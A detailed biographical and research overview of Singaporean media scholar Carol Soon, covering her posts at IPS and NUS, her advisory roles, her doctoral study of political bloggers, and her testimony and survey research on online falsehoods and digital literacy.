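# Carol Soon: career and research on media, false information and online safety in Singapore

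## Education, posts and advisory roles

Carol Soon (full name Soon Wan Ting) is a Singaporean media researcher. She is Associate Professor (Practice) and Deputy Head of the Department of Communications and New Media (CNM) at the National University of Singapore (NUS), a title she used in her September 2026 commentary *Will Meta’s US settlement change how Singapore regulates social media?* She studies political blogging and elections in Singapore, false information, and public policy on citizen engagement and online safety. Before joining CNM's staff, she worked for more than a decade at the Institute of Policy Studies (IPS), a public-policy research institute, and many online biographies still place her there.

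IPS opened in 1988 as an independent think tank and joined NUS in 2008 as a research centre of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy. On 1 April 2026 it left the School and became a university-level research institute with its own board of governors (Institute of Policy Studies, 2026). Soon had left IPS by then, so it was part of the School throughout her time there.

The institute has close ties to government but is not a government department. Its founding patron is Goh Chok Tong, a former prime minister, and Mothership's *IPS breaks away from Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy* (2026) lists the diplomats Tommy Koh, Chan Heng Chee and Ong Keng Yong among its former directors. Public money also pays for some of its research. For example, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information funded Chew, Soon and Kaur's *Online Harms in Singapore, from Evidence to Action*, a study of how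 Singaporeans judge online harms and the laws against them.

### From communication campaigns to a doctorate

Before joining NUS, Soon developed communication campaigns for commercial and non-profit organisations, according to a 2017 speaker biography from the conference ACPC, which doesn't give the employers or the years. She also took a master's degree in communication studies (M.C.S.) at Nanyang Technological University. The title page of her doctoral thesis lists the degree without a date.

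She wrote that thesis, *Blogging as Collective Action* (2011), at CNM, the department where she now teaches, with Hichang Cho as her adviser. It is about how political bloggers in Singapore move from writing online to activism offline. In the acknowledgments, Soon thanks Vedi Hadiz and Weiyu Zhang for their comments, and Han Woo Park as a collaborator and mentor.

She was already teaching as a student, and CNM named her Best Teaching Scholar in 2009 and 2010. In 2011 the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences, which includes CNM, gave her its teaching award for graduate students. Coursalytics' *Carol Soon*, a page in a directory of executive courses, reproduces an older CV that lists all three awards. The CV seems to date from around 2020, since its opening matches ServDes2020's *Carol Soon*, a biography for a conference planned for 2020 but delayed by the pandemic until February 2021. Her later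 biographies leave them out, as is common for awards won as a student, so the CV is the only source for the three awards.

From August to December 2012, the year after her doctorate, she was a research fellow at Murdoch University's Asia Research Centre in Australia, on an Australian government Endeavour fellowship. ACPC confirms the award and the year, while the host and the months are from her CV.

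### The years at the Institute of Policy Studies

Soon was a research fellow at IPS by February 2013, though her biographies do not give the date she joined. In May 2013 her paper on Singapore's political bloggers won the prize for top peer-reviewed paper at the Conference for E-Democracy and Open Government in Krems, Austria. In 2015 the Lee Kuan Yew School gave her its Research Excellence Award, according to ACPC and a 2020 speaker biography from the Milken Institute, an American think tank.

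By 2017 she was a senior research fellow and led the institute's research cluster on arts, culture and media. By 2020 she was leading its Society and Culture department, according to the Milken Institute. A 2022 seminar page, *Carol Soon*, still listed her as a senior research fellow. She had been promoted to principal research fellow by 25 September 2023, when she was a panellist at a symposium on online harms, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2023).

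Soon continued to head the department after her promotion. A speaker biography from TSPA, the professional association for people who work on trust and safety at internet companies, lists both titles together. So does *Safeguarding Elections from Threats Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that Soon published with her research assistant Samantha Quek in August 2024.

Soon worked with the Ministry of Health on Singapore's first Citizens' Jury in 2017, and in 2018 she gave evidence to a parliamentary committee on online falsehoods. She was also a principal investigator, the lead researcher on a funded project, at the NUS Centre for Trusted Internet and Community. The Milken Institute listed her in that role in 2020, and she still used the title in September 2024.

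Her own descriptions of her interests changed over the period. In 2017 ACPC listed digital engagement, digital inclusion, surveillance and deliberative practices, in which citizens discuss a policy question at length before giving a view on it. False information came first in the Milken Institute's list in 2020. By 2026 IPUR's *Carol Soon*, a biography on the site of an NUS institute that studies how the public understands risk, listed media regulation and digital policy, social media governance, online safety and digital literacy. Biographies of this kind are partly advertising, and researchers adjust them to the audience, so the order of a list may not mean much. Still, the lists shift from how people use the internet towards how it may affect them and who should regulate it.

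She continued teaching while at IPS. She taught a course on new media and politics for the University Scholars Programme, a multidisciplinary programme for NUS undergraduates. She also taught one on media, public opinion and public policy at the Lee Kuan Yew School, whose students are mostly graduates in or entering public service. The course titles come from her CV, but the Milken Institute confirms that she taught in both places, and ACPC says she taught the School's course in 2017. The CV also lists an April 2016 session on new media and policy communication, part of a leadership course for officers of the Indian Revenue Service, India's tax administration. ACPC mentions several other NUS courses in advanced communications and media research, without dates.

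### The move to Communications and New Media

Soon appears to have moved from IPS to CNM between late September 2024 and early February 2025, judging by the bylines on her newspaper commentaries. *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections*, which she wrote with Quek and NUS republished on 23 September 2024, still described her as a principal research fellow at IPS. *Online harms: Can app stores be effective gatekeepers?*, which NUS carried on 3 February 2025, listed her at CNM. These dates are approximate because no announcement gives the exact date she left IPS and a byline can lag behind an appointment by some weeks.

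The author note to *The AI-fuelled child exploitation crisis is global*, an April 2025 commentary by Chew, Lim and Soon, gives her new rank as associate professor at CNM. *Why are the videos you see getting more extreme?*, by Soon and Chew, published that May, gives the full title, "Associate Professor (Practice)".

Soon may have become Deputy Head between July and 24 November 2025. In July, NUS listed her commentary *In the age of AI, it's our human traits that will help us thrive* with only her professorial title, though a short byline could have left out the deputy headship. By 24 November, she was signing as Deputy Head in *Fighting online harms for a safer digital space in Singapore*, an article for the Tech for Good Institute, a non-profit that studies technology and society in Southeast Asia.

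Universities generally give professorships with "Practice" in the title, such as Soon's, to people with long experience in government, business or a profession, and value that experience alongside or in place of scholarly publications. Such posts are commonly outside the tenure track, the route by which academics earn a permanent position through research. The terms differ between universities, and Soon's biographies do not give hers. She is a little unusual in having had a doctorate and a list of journal articles well before she took the post. "Practice" presumably refers to her more than a decade of policy research at IPS and her earlier work on corporate campaigns.

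CNM suits someone with that background because it combines professional training with scholarship. The department teaches communication management and interactive media design as well as cultural studies and computational research on media.

Soon continued to work with IPS after changing employers. In November 2025 the institute published the working paper from the ministry-funded study, *Online Harms in Singapore: From Evidence to Action*, with Soon listed as second author under her CNM title. The lead author, Chew Han Ei, is a senior research fellow at IPS who also wrote the April and May commentaries with her. The third author, Harkiran Kaur, was also at IPS. This is one reason Soon's name still appears on the institute's publications, and readers who see it there can easily mistake her for a member of staff.

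### Advisory roles

Soon has been Vice Chair of Singapore's Media Literacy Council since at least 2020 and kept the role when she changed jobs. The council leads efforts across government, business and the voluntary sector to improve digital literacy, the knowledge and habits people need to find, judge and use information online. IPUR lists her as the current Vice Chair and as serving on the National Crime Prevention Council, a non-profit that teaches the public how to avoid becoming victims of crime. Because of scams, avoiding crime increasingly depends on how people behave online.

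Both councils are part of the official effort on online safety. In her November 2025 article, Soon listed them among the public education schemes that government agencies support, and wrote that such schemes reach different groups, including young people, parents and the elderly. She therefore helps to run some of the programmes that come up in her research, which gives her a close view of how they work but also makes her less of an outside critic than her university post alone would suggest.

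Soon is a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Information Integrity. These councils are panels of experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society who serve limited terms and advise on a single theme, in this case whether people can rely on the information that reaches them. The publisher's page for *Online Trust and Safety* (2026), which she co-edited with McLoughlin, Lee and colleagues, lists this membership and her vice chairmanship of the Media Literacy Council.

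Soon is Adjunct Principal Scientist at the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, a post she holds alongside her main job. The centre is part of the Institute of High Performance Computing at A*STAR, Singapore's public agency for scientific research. It develops technical tools against harmful content such as deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI. The author note to Soon and Quek's election commentary lists the post in September 2024, when she was still at IPS, and IPUR, her current employer, lists it now.

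For several years Soon was also Associate Director of the Asia Journalism Fellowship, which brings experienced journalists from across Asia together to learn from one another. IPS hosts it with Temasek Foundation, a Singapore philanthropic organisation, and it had taken in 238 fellows since 2009, according to the Institute of Policy Studies' *IPS Update* (2026). Soon held the role in 2020 and 2022, and TSPA lists it beside her later rank of principal research fellow. Her 2026 biography doesn't mention it, and she probably gave it up when she left IPS, since the fellowship belongs to the institute.

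Soon's CV from around 2020 lists a few more roles that her short IPUR biography does not. She sat on a panel of experts on partnerships and engagement, which the Civil Service College, the government's training school for officials, ran with the Ministry of Culture, Community and Youth. She also advised the Singapore University of Technology and Design on its humanities, arts and social sciences programme, and was a volunteer mentor with Advisory SG and Voices of Asia. None of these roles has a known end date, and their absence from the IPUR biography does not establish that she resigned.

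## Research on political blogs and elections

Soon's early research is mostly about Singaporeans who were blogging about politics around 2010. Her doctoral thesis is the main study of them, and several later articles draw on the same interviews.

The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, and many laws regulate the press, associations and public assembly. Blogs were cheap and let critics bypass newspapers that many of them saw as the ruling party's mouthpiece. In 2008 a group calling itself Bloggers 13 held a press conference to propose looser regulation of the internet. Soon wanted to know why some bloggers joined campaigns like this while others only wrote.

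### The questions and the theories

The thesis has three research questions. The first is whether activist bloggers share a collective identity, a sense of being a "we" with common aims and a common opponent, and if so, what it is like. The second is what part social networks play in bringing political bloggers into activism, and the third is what part internet technologies play.

Soon combined two theories of social movements. Resource mobilisation theory, which dates from the 1960s and early 1970s, treats a movement much like other organisations. People weigh the costs and benefits before they join, and the movement recruits them through contacts and incentives. Critics objected that this theory neglects culture and identity. New social movement theory, associated with Manuel Castells and Alberto Melucci, starts from identity. It holds that people act together because they share a politics,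 an ideology or a culture, and not only because they belong to the same class. However, it explains little about how movements recruit people.

Soon expected both identity and networks to matter. She also expected online contacts to lead to offline action only where a blogger's online and offline networks overlapped.

### Finding the bloggers

Nobody had a list of Singapore's political bloggers, so Soon built one over four weeks in January and February 2010. She searched Google and Yahoo, checked sites that collected local blog posts, and then followed links from each blog to others. She excluded personal diaries and blogs about shopping, which left 224 political blogs.

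She invited the bloggers by email or in their blogs' comment sections, and 76 of them (33.9%) answered the survey. She also interviewed 41 bloggers for about an hour each. Most interviews took place between February and April 2010, though some date from March 2009. She later showed ten interviewees a summary of her analysis, and all ten agreed with it. Their agreement is some evidence that she represented them fairly, but not that they saw themselves accurately.

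Of the 76, 88.2% were men, 67.1% had a degree and 51% were aged 15 to 35. They included lawyers, doctors, engineers, artists and a pre-school teacher.

*New Media and Collective Action* (2013), Soon's article for the IPS newsletter, defines activism as any activity meant to change opinions or behaviour on an issue, or to change regulations. By this definition, 50 of the 76 bloggers (65.8%) had been activists in the previous three years. The most common activity was signing a petition, which 34 had done. That is 68% of the activists but only about 45% of the whole sample. The newsletter gives the 68% in a table whose title refers to "political bloggers", so it is easy to mistake for a share of the whole sample. Twenty had been to a rally or demonstration, which is 40% of the activists and 26% of the sample.

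The 65.8% is not a good estimate for all 224 bloggers either. People who had already campaigned in public were probably more willing to discuss it with a researcher, and Soon warned that her sample might contain too many activists from established organisations. The true share could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the 148 bloggers who didn't reply were activists, to 88%, if all of them were.

The definition is also broad, since either signing an online petition or campaigning for an opposition party made someone an activist. Soon dealt with this by dividing her interviewees into 16 "offline-based" activists, who belonged to parties or established groups, 10 "online-based" activists, who did most of their campaigning on the internet, and 15 non-activists. The line between activists and non-activists is still unclear. She treats a law student she calls Brian as an online-based activist because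 he signed petitions, but one passage of the thesis lists him among the non-activists.

### A shared identity

All 41 interviewees wanted to publish views they thought the mainstream media left out. The activists also called themselves "socio-political bloggers" and felt they belonged to a community of them. Soon calls this a shared consciousness. The non-activists mostly lacked it. One described his blog as a personal diary, and another said he didn't tie himself to groups of bloggers.

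Soon's *Collective Identity and Political Bloggers' Activism* (2013) also describes three practices that activists saw as setting their blogging apart: using their real names, keeping their private lives out of their posts, and arguing from facts instead of ranting. The government and the mainstream media were their common adversary. Non-activists sometimes complained about both, but they were generally content with the political system and did not want to help change it.

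This is how the activists described themselves. Soon did not analyse their posts to check it, but suggested doing so in future work. Soon and Sim (2015), in *Individualized and Depoliticized*, later wrote that most English-language bloggers were acerbic about the government, citing a 2013 study by Soon and Tan among other work. That fits what the activists said about other bloggers, but does not show whether the activists themselves were more measured.

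The activists still had their own causes, such as gay rights, film censorship or migrant workers. The members of Bloggers 13 agreed about internet regulation, but one of them suspected that others in the group opposed gay rights on religious grounds. Soon calls this "collective individualism". Bloggers felt part of a group when they campaigned together, and asserted their individuality when they wrote for their own causes and competed for readers. The individualism was stronger among online-based activists.

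The term describes these loose coalitions well but does little to explain which ones last. It applies equally to Bloggers 13, who finished their joint proposal, and to SG Human Rights, which disbanded because its members wanted to do things their own way.

The survey gives some support to the link between motives and activism. Soon used Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. The correlation between political motives for blogging and activism was 0.283 (p = 0.014), so the two rankings share only about 8% of their variation (0.283 squared). The correlation for personal motives was −0.085 (p = 0.472), which can't be told apart from zero in a sample of this size. Soon nevertheless took it as a sign that non-activists were more likely to blog for personal reasons. The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, though her interviews do suggest it.

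### Friends, organisations and online contacts

Soon had already studied bloggers' networks in a 2011 paper with Hichang Cho, her doctoral adviser, on the links among bloggers, political parties, civil society organisations and new media groups. According to Soon and Sim, the paper found that bloggers tended to link to others with similar politics, and that the network resembled offline social networks, in which most members are a few steps apart and a small number have far more connections than the rest. Links alone don't show why bloggers made them or whom the bloggers knew offline, so for her thesis Soon asked the bloggers directly.

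Each blogger could name up to ten people involved in activism from each of three networks. The informal network consisted of friends, family and acquaintances, the formal one of people known through organisations, and the online one of people whose sites the blogger linked to. Seventy bloggers answered, 46 of them activists. The table gives the averages, and the last three rows use a scale from 1 to 5.

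| | Informal | Formal | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People named by activists | 5.15 | 4.93 | 4.35 |
| People named by non-activists | 1.75 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Activists' frequency of contact | 3.37 | 3.09 | 2.63 |
| Activists' trust | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.51 |
| How often activists sought information | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.72 |

Activists knew more activists than non-activists did. The true gap may be larger, because activists could name only people who had taken part in one specific campaign, while non-activists could name people from any campaign.

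From the lower rows, Soon concluded that each network had its own role. Friends provided trust and close ties, organisations provided information, and online contacts introduced people who would not otherwise have met. The evidence for the role of organisations is weak. Activists sought information from them barely more often than from friends (3.23 against 3.15), and the test across the three networks gave p = 0.057, which Soon called significant although it misses the usual cut-off of 0.05. The networks also overlap. Of the 24 activists with contacts in both the informal and the formal network, 15 named some of the same people in each. Soon attributes this to campaign colleagues becoming friends over the years.

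She also concluded that online contacts had little influence on whether someone became an activist. Activists reported more trust in their online contacts, and more influence from them, than non-activists did, but the differences were not statistically significant. These tests included at most 39 bloggers, so they could easily have missed a real difference. In the interviews, which are better evidence here, several activists said they had to meet people face to face before they could trust or work with them.

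Soon acknowledges that a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether knowing activists leads people into activism or campaigning leads them to meet other activists. Her interviews include clear cases of recruitment. A law student joined two campaigns because a schoolmate asked him to, and a pre-school teacher began her activism after other activists contacted her through her blog. For online networks, though, Soon thought that activism shaped people's connections rather than the reverse. Activists linked to their allies, while non-activists avoided such links so as not to seem to endorse anyone.

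The reasons non-activists gave for staying out also count against the network explanation. Only three of them (11.5%) said it was because they didn't know anyone involved. More said they didn't have time (34.6%) or didn't want to get involved (26.9%).

Soon lists other limits. Her respondents had to recall names, whereas many earlier studies gave people a list. The sample was too small to compare her three groups of bloggers statistically. The findings may also be specific to Singapore, where many people associate activism with breaking the law.

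### What the internet was used for

Activists used the internet more than non-activists to find like-minded people (3.77 against 2.77 on the five-point scale), to give information about their activism (3.77 against 2.08) and to encourage direct action (3.69 against 2.23). They were no more likely to use their blogs to promote discussion (3.85 against 3.88).

Many interviewees were already moving to Facebook. Bloggers largely did not know who their readers were, whereas a Facebook group gave activists a list of likely supporters. One opposition politician said his blog's daily views rose from fewer than 200 to between 400 and 500 after he posted a link on Facebook to an article about public transport. Most interviewees saw little use for Twitter.

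At the end of the thesis, Soon writes that her evidence supports optimistic claims about the power of blogs to transform society, if bloggers also have a shared identity and offline ties. This goes too far, because she measured whether bloggers took part in campaigns, not whether the campaigns changed anything. The same politician credited his blog with getting the government to add 150 train trips, but his own account is the only evidence for this.

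### The articles that followed

Soon's *Collective Action "Going Digital"* (2013) uses the interviews with the 26 activists, 22 men and four women, to examine how the internet helped them overcome three obstacles to joining a movement: doubting that it would achieve anything, not knowing anyone in it, and not having the time. Bloggers 13, for example, saved time by meeting once and writing the rest of their proposal by email and in a shared online document. A journalism professor told Soon that he used to turn down requests to look over a press release because he would have had to wait by a fax machine or go to a meeting, but that he could now do it at midnight.

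The article shows how people who were already activists used the internet, but it can't establish that the internet made them activists, because it leaves out the 15 non-activists, who also had blogs and email.

In *Uniting Political Bloggers in Diversity* (2014), Soon and Randy Kluver return to all 41 interviews and the question of identity. They rename the mixture of group feeling and independence "individualized collectiveness" and argue that offline activism and existing friendships with other activists strengthen it.

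In another paper on the thesis data, Soon and Cho compared activists in established organisations with those in temporary online groups. Activists in established organisations felt more social influence and a stronger sense of belonging, but members of the online groups also had strong ties and kept in touch after their campaigns ended. The thesis describes the online groups' relationships less favourably, as mainly professional. Only ten of the interviewees were online-based activists, so there is little evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

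These articles do not confirm the thesis independently, because they rest on the same bloggers at the same moment.

### Blogs in Chinese, Malay and Tamil

The earlier studies were about English-language blogs, although Singapore has three other official languages. *Study on Chinese, Malay and Tamil Blogospheres in Singapore* (Soon, Arun and colleagues, 2015) found 201 blogs in Chinese, 30 in Malay and 20 in Tamil. It included only blogs with some connection to Singapore.

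Soon and Sim analysed the Chinese blogs in detail and called them "individualized and depoliticized". Sixty per cent were online diaries. About three-quarters had posts on personal experiences such as travel and meals, while 19% had occasional comments on policy or politics. Only about 4%, or roughly eight blogs, were mainly about Singapore politics, though elsewhere the article gives the figure as "less than 10%".

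The Chinese bloggers differed from the activists in the thesis in more than subject matter. Almost 90% of the Chinese blogs displayed badges, but these were mostly for things like blogging awards, and none supported the well-known local campaigns that English-language blogs promoted. The few political bloggers were moderate in tone and mostly anonymous. Chinese bloggers also treated the mainstream press as a source rather than an adversary. One likely reason is that a quarter of those whose occupation was known worked in the media.

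Soon and Sim place this in the context of past conflict between the state and the Chinese-educated, including arrests of newspaper executives and the merger of the Chinese-language Nanyang University into NUS in 1980. Caution is therefore a plausible explanation for the quiet, but the study doesn't establish it. Soon and Sim left open whether the political bloggers stayed anonymous to avoid trouble.

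The search for Soon's thesis found 224 political blogs in English, and the later search for Chinese blogs found around eight. Despite this large difference, the two studies can't show that a typical English-language blog was more political than a typical Chinese one. Soon selected only political blogs for the thesis and excluded diaries, while the Chinese sample included every kind of blog.

Soon and colleagues found that political discussion in Malay had moved to Facebook, where a study of blogs would miss it. Tamil blogs covered politics and current affairs, but mostly those of India. Most of the bloggers were long-term residents born outside Singapore.

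### Blogs at election time

Elections had first drawn several of the activists online. During the 1997 general election, one of Soon's interviewees, then a university student, helped publish daily reports on political rallies on an internet bulletin board. A founder of The Online Citizen, a group blog begun in 2006, told Soon that election photographs had finally convinced him to start it. He thought *The Straits Times*, the main English-language daily, chose angles that hid the size of opposition crowds. By 2010, a member of the opposition Workers' Party saw its youth wing's Facebook page as a source of helpers for the next election, though she didn't know how many would turn up.

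These accounts show why opposition supporters valued the internet, but not whether it won them votes, because Soon questioned bloggers and not voters. The best-known claim that it did comes from neighbouring Malaysia, where the prime minister said his government's neglect of blogs had contributed to the opposition's gains in 2008. She reports his statement but is cautious about the claim, writing only that online criticism "supposedly" led to the gains.

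Soon and Sim collected their sample of Chinese blogs between November 2013 and January 2014, when there was no major political event. They noted that the bloggers who did write about politics tended to do so during events such as a general election. A sample from an election period might well have contained more political posts.

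## Research and testimony on false information

In January 2018, Singapore's Parliament set up the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods. Soon and Shawn Goh, a research assistant at IPS, had reviewed international research on the subject in 2017, and they were the first witnesses at the committee's public hearings, on 14 March 2018. There was still little data on how Singaporeans dealt with false information, and the two later ran a three-phase study to collect more.

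### Testimony to the Select Committee

Soon and Goh told the committee that falsehoods endanger national security and public order by exploiting existing divisions in a society, according to the Parliament of Singapore's summary of the day's evidence, *Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* (2018). The summary's examples come from abroad, such as a Twitter video falsely presented as showing Muslims in London celebrating a terrorist attack in Paris.

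They also explained why false beliefs are hard to correct. People look for information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias) and hold on to those beliefs despite counter-evidence (motivated reasoning). Repetition makes a claim seem true. Debunking a claim can even strengthen belief in it (the backfire effect). Most people who read a false story also never see the fact-check.

Soon and Goh said existing law had gaps that new laws could fill. They left it to the government to choose between amending old laws and writing a new one. They also suggested an independent panel to advise when it is unclear whether a statement is false.

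Their own IPS Commons commentary, *To tackle deliberate online falsehoods, look also to non-legislative efforts*, has a different emphasis. It is based on the written submission they made in a personal capacity. They accept that legislation can play a role but argue that it can't be the only solution, because the law will always lag behind the technology and citizens may come to rely on the authorities to tell truth from fiction for them.

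Soon and Goh therefore wanted three other measures. The first was for platforms such as Facebook, Google and Twitter to regulate themselves, although they noted doubts that companies would put this ahead of profit. The second was for groups outside the government to check facts and supplement its own site, Factually, because people who distrust the government are more likely to believe rumours, and a falsehood may be about the government itself. The third was to teach critical literacy in the core school curriculum, so that people learn to question a source's motives and notice their own biases.

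The committee's summary omits the proposals on platforms and schools, perhaps only because its members didn't ask about them that day. The two accounts are compatible, since both show Soon and Goh accepting legislation as one measure among several. But someone who read only the summary would think they favoured a new law more strongly than they did.

According to Parliament of Singapore's *Summary of Evidence* (2018), several activists and writers who appeared on 27 March opposed new legislation or saw little need for it. Howard Lee, a former website editor, rejected legislation altogether and wanted fact-checking bodies and independent councils. The journalist Kirsten Han thought existing powers were enough, though under further questioning she accepted that an elected government could have a way to take content down. Ngiam Shih Tung of the human rights group Maruah preferred to apply existing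 law or make small changes to it. However, Terry Xu of The Online Citizen, the group blog whose founder Soon had interviewed for her thesis, wanted more effective laws for certain situations.

Lee and Soon agreed about fact-checking but disagreed over whether existing law had gaps. Jolovan Wham, a social worker, saw no evidence of online falsehoods and did not consider them a major issue in Singapore. Foreign examples like Soon and Goh's could not show whether Singapore had a problem. The committee later concluded that foreign states had run information operations against Singapore, but it heard some of the evidence in private, so outsiders can't assess that part.

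The Parliament of Singapore's *Report of the Select Committee on Deliberate Online Falsehoods* contains 22 recommendations, including public education, better journalism, a fact-checking coalition and new legislation. In May 2019 Parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which lets the government order corrections to falsehoods that threaten the public interest. Ministers decide when to use the Act and are not required to consult a panel like the one Soon and Goh had suggested.

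Nothing links the law specifically to their testimony. The committee heard 65 individuals and organisations, and some argued for legislation much more forcefully. Goh Yihan, a law dean who appeared on the same day as Soon, said outright that Singapore needed a new law written for online falsehoods.

### Phase one: a manipulated news article

*Singaporeans' Susceptibility to False Information* (Soon and Goh, 2021) reported the first phase of a three-phase study funded by the Ministry of Communications and Information. Interviewers visited randomly selected households in November and December 2019 and surveyed 2,011 citizens and permanent residents.

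Earlier surveys had often asked people to judge headlines, which digital literacy courses tell them not to do. Soon and Goh instead doctored a real article from a Singapore news organisation. They kept the organisation's logo but changed the web address so it no longer matched. They also made the headline sensational, added grammatical errors and cited an invented "Ministry of Health and Hygiene".

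Of the 1,960 people who judged the article, 32.5% called it untrustworthy, 27% a little trustworthy, 34.6% trustworthy and 6% very trustworthy. Soon and Goh combined the last three groups and concluded that more than two-thirds trusted it. This counts "a little trustworthy" as trust, though a doubtful person might well choose that answer when the only lower option is "untrustworthy". Counting only the last two groups, 40.6% trusted the article, which is still a lot for one with so many faults.

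The logo seems to have mattered most. Among respondents who trusted the article, 68% said they did so because it came from a well-known source, and 39.5% because it cited official authorities. Among those who didn't trust it, 73% pointed to the web address and 52.9% to the excessive punctuation and capital letters. Respondents picked these reasons from a list, so some may have noticed the web address only when they saw it listed.

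Soon and Goh then used logistic regression, which estimates how each trait relates to the odds of trusting the article, with the other traits held constant. The table shows their coefficients converted into changes in those odds.

| Trait | Coefficient | Change in odds of trusting the article |
|---|---|---|
| Older age (per unit) | 0.114 | +12% |
| Private rather than public housing | −0.429 | −35% |
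| Trust in local online-only news sites or blogs (per unit) | 0.130 | +14% |
| Belief that news one disagrees with is likely to be false (per unit) | 0.220 | +25% |
| Confidence in telling real from false information (per unit) | −0.649 | −48% |
| Medium rather than low knowledge of the media | −0.277 | −24% |
| High rather than low knowledge of the media | −0.595 | −45% |

A change in odds is larger than the matching change in probability. If someone had a 67.5% chance of trusting the article, the survey average, lowering the odds by 35% would reduce that chance to about 58%. High media knowledge would reduce it to about 53%.

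Soon and Goh ranked confidence, media knowledge and housing as the strongest influences because these had the largest coefficients. That ranking is doubtful because housing has only two values in the model while age has more, so age's small effect per unit could add up to a larger one between the youngest and oldest respondents.

Together, the traits explain only a modest part of who trusted the article. The model's Nagelkerke R-square, a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.159. Soon and Goh also chose these traits by starting with many candidates and removing those that weren't statistically significant, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are.

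Two questions meant to measure confirmation bias gave different results. People who thought that news they disagreed with was likely to be false did worse, but people who said they trusted news they agreed with did not. Neither education nor income predicted how well people did once the model included the other traits. Soon and Goh took the finding on education to mean that people need specific knowledge of how the media work, which general schooling doesn't provide.

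They also sorted respondents into four types by their use of news, trust, confidence, knowledge and bias. The "informationally savvy" were the least likely to trust the article, but 46.9% of them did. The figure was 63.6% for the "overconfident", 73.1% for the "disengaged" and 77.7% for the "diffident", who had the least confidence. The "overconfident" were more confident than their knowledge of the media warranted, but they were slightly less likely to trust the article than the sample as a whole.

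Testing people with a single doctored article can show that many overlook warning signs when a familiar logo is present, but measuring how well they tell true from false also requires a genuine article for comparison. With only the doctored article, someone who distrusts all news would pass, while someone who trusts everything with that logo would fail despite being right about most of the organisation's real articles.

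The rest of the survey relied on self-reports, which have a different weakness because people cannot report false information they failed to recognise. Older respondents said they encountered false information less often than younger ones, but they were more likely to trust the doctored article. Soon and Goh acknowledged that older people may not have noticed the false information they encountered.

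The self-reports are more useful for showing what people do with content they already suspect. About three-quarters of those who had come across false information on social networking sites ignored it at least sometimes, and the share was similar on messaging apps. Only 17% at least sometimes told the person or organisation that had posted it on a social networking site, compared with about 41% on messaging apps, where the sender is more often someone they know. In their summary, Soon and Goh describe this group as "a small minority" on both, which makes messaging app users sound less active than they reported being.

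To check information, 62% at least sometimes asked family, friends or colleagues, while 22.7% used a fact-checking website. Of the 839 respondents who had passed on false information, 70.4% said they did so because it came from someone close to them.

### Phase two: watching people check

For the second phase, the researchers used self-confrontation interviews, in which people watch a recording of their own behaviour and explain it, because a survey can't show what people do when they check a claim. *Study on Singaporeans and False Information Phase Two and Phase Three* (Soon, Goh and Bala Krishnan, 2023) describes interviews with 50 people from the first survey. The interviews took place between July and October 2020, 30 in person and 20 over Zoom.

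Each participant first spent five minutes browsing the news as usual. The interviewer then gave them an article from the website Health Nut News, which claimed that a test of 5G mobile technology had killed birds. Participants had 10 to 15 minutes to decide whether the article was true. Software recorded the screen throughout. Afterwards the interviewer played the recording back, pausing to ask what the participant had been looking at and thinking.

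Most participants concluded that the article was untrustworthy. Some thought the photograph of dead birds looked staged, or that the site's logo, HNN, imitated CNN's. Others objected to the alarmist tone or found that the author had no relevant expertise. Many searched Google and preferred results from established news organisations. Fact-checks by Snopes and Full Fact appeared near the top of the results for many participants. Almost none had heard of either site, and some avoided the links because they looked suspicious.

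Many participants also reasoned that 5G must be safe because the Singapore government had approved it. They reached the right answer without checking the claim about the birds, but the same reasoning would mislead them if an official source were wrong or a fake one looked official.

The savvy participants were more likely to practise lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check it against other sources. The others mostly stayed on the page and judged its look and wording, or went by gut feeling. In the phase-one survey, the diffident had been the most likely to trust the doctored article, but in phase two they were among the more sceptical, along with the savvy. With only 12 or 13 people of each type, this could be chance. It could also mean that people who doubt their own judgement do better when they have time to check.

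Participants probably checked more carefully than they do at home because a researcher had asked them to. The researchers chose people who were comfortable using a laptop, so they probably missed some of those who struggle most online. Most participants rejected the Health Nut News article, whereas most survey respondents had trusted the doctored one to some degree. One likely reason is that the source was unfamiliar to participants and lacked the logo of a news organisation they knew.

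Participants' main reasons for not correcting others were that they found it hard to be "100 per cent sure" that something was false and did not want to strain their relationships. Some, especially the less savvy, thought the government, the media and the platforms should deal with the problem.

This reluctance matters most on messaging apps, where Soon and Goh thought POFMA had limited effect because the channels are closed. Their answer was "network immunity", in which people correct falsehoods among their own friends and family. They recommended that literacy programmes teach people how to do this tactfully, but the study didn't test whether such lessons work. Soon also edited a volume on mobile communication and online falsehoods in Asia.

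### Phase three: testing the S.U.R.E. programme

The third phase tested S.U.R.E., a programme the National Library Board launched in 2013 to teach the public to check a source, understand what they read, research further and evaluate it. The board used three versions: a slideshow with a presenter speaking on screen, an animated video with narration and an infographic. Soon wrote in *Targeted approach needed to boost digital literacy* that the researchers worked with the board on the test.

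The researchers randomly assigned 1,388 people from the first survey, all of whom had agreed to further contact and had answered in English, to three groups, one for each version. Of these, 1,015 took part between November 2020 and January 2021, with 353 in the slideshow group, 339 in the infographic group and 323 in the video group. Participants answered questions about their version immediately after going through it.

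Soon and colleagues report that the slideshow did best. People found it the clearest, most useful and most interesting version, and it gave them a better understanding of the programme and more confidence in applying it. The video came second overall but was the most visually attractive, and the infographic came last. Older people were the least likely to find the programme useful or clear, and remembered the least of it. People with more education or income remembered more.

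Participants were randomly assigned, so the result is good evidence that the slideshow worked better than the other versions on the day. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that the presenter made the difference, because the versions also differed in pace and layout. For example, some participants found the video too long and too fast.

The test also can't show how effective the programme is, because every group received some version of it. The researchers repeated two questions about confidence from phase one, but about a year had passed, including most of the first year of the pandemic, and people may have changed for other reasons. A survey straight after a lesson doesn't show what people will remember a month later.

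Participants also judged an article that a Singapore news organisation had published. Recognising sound reporting is a different skill from spotting a fake, so the results can't simply be compared with those from the doctored article.

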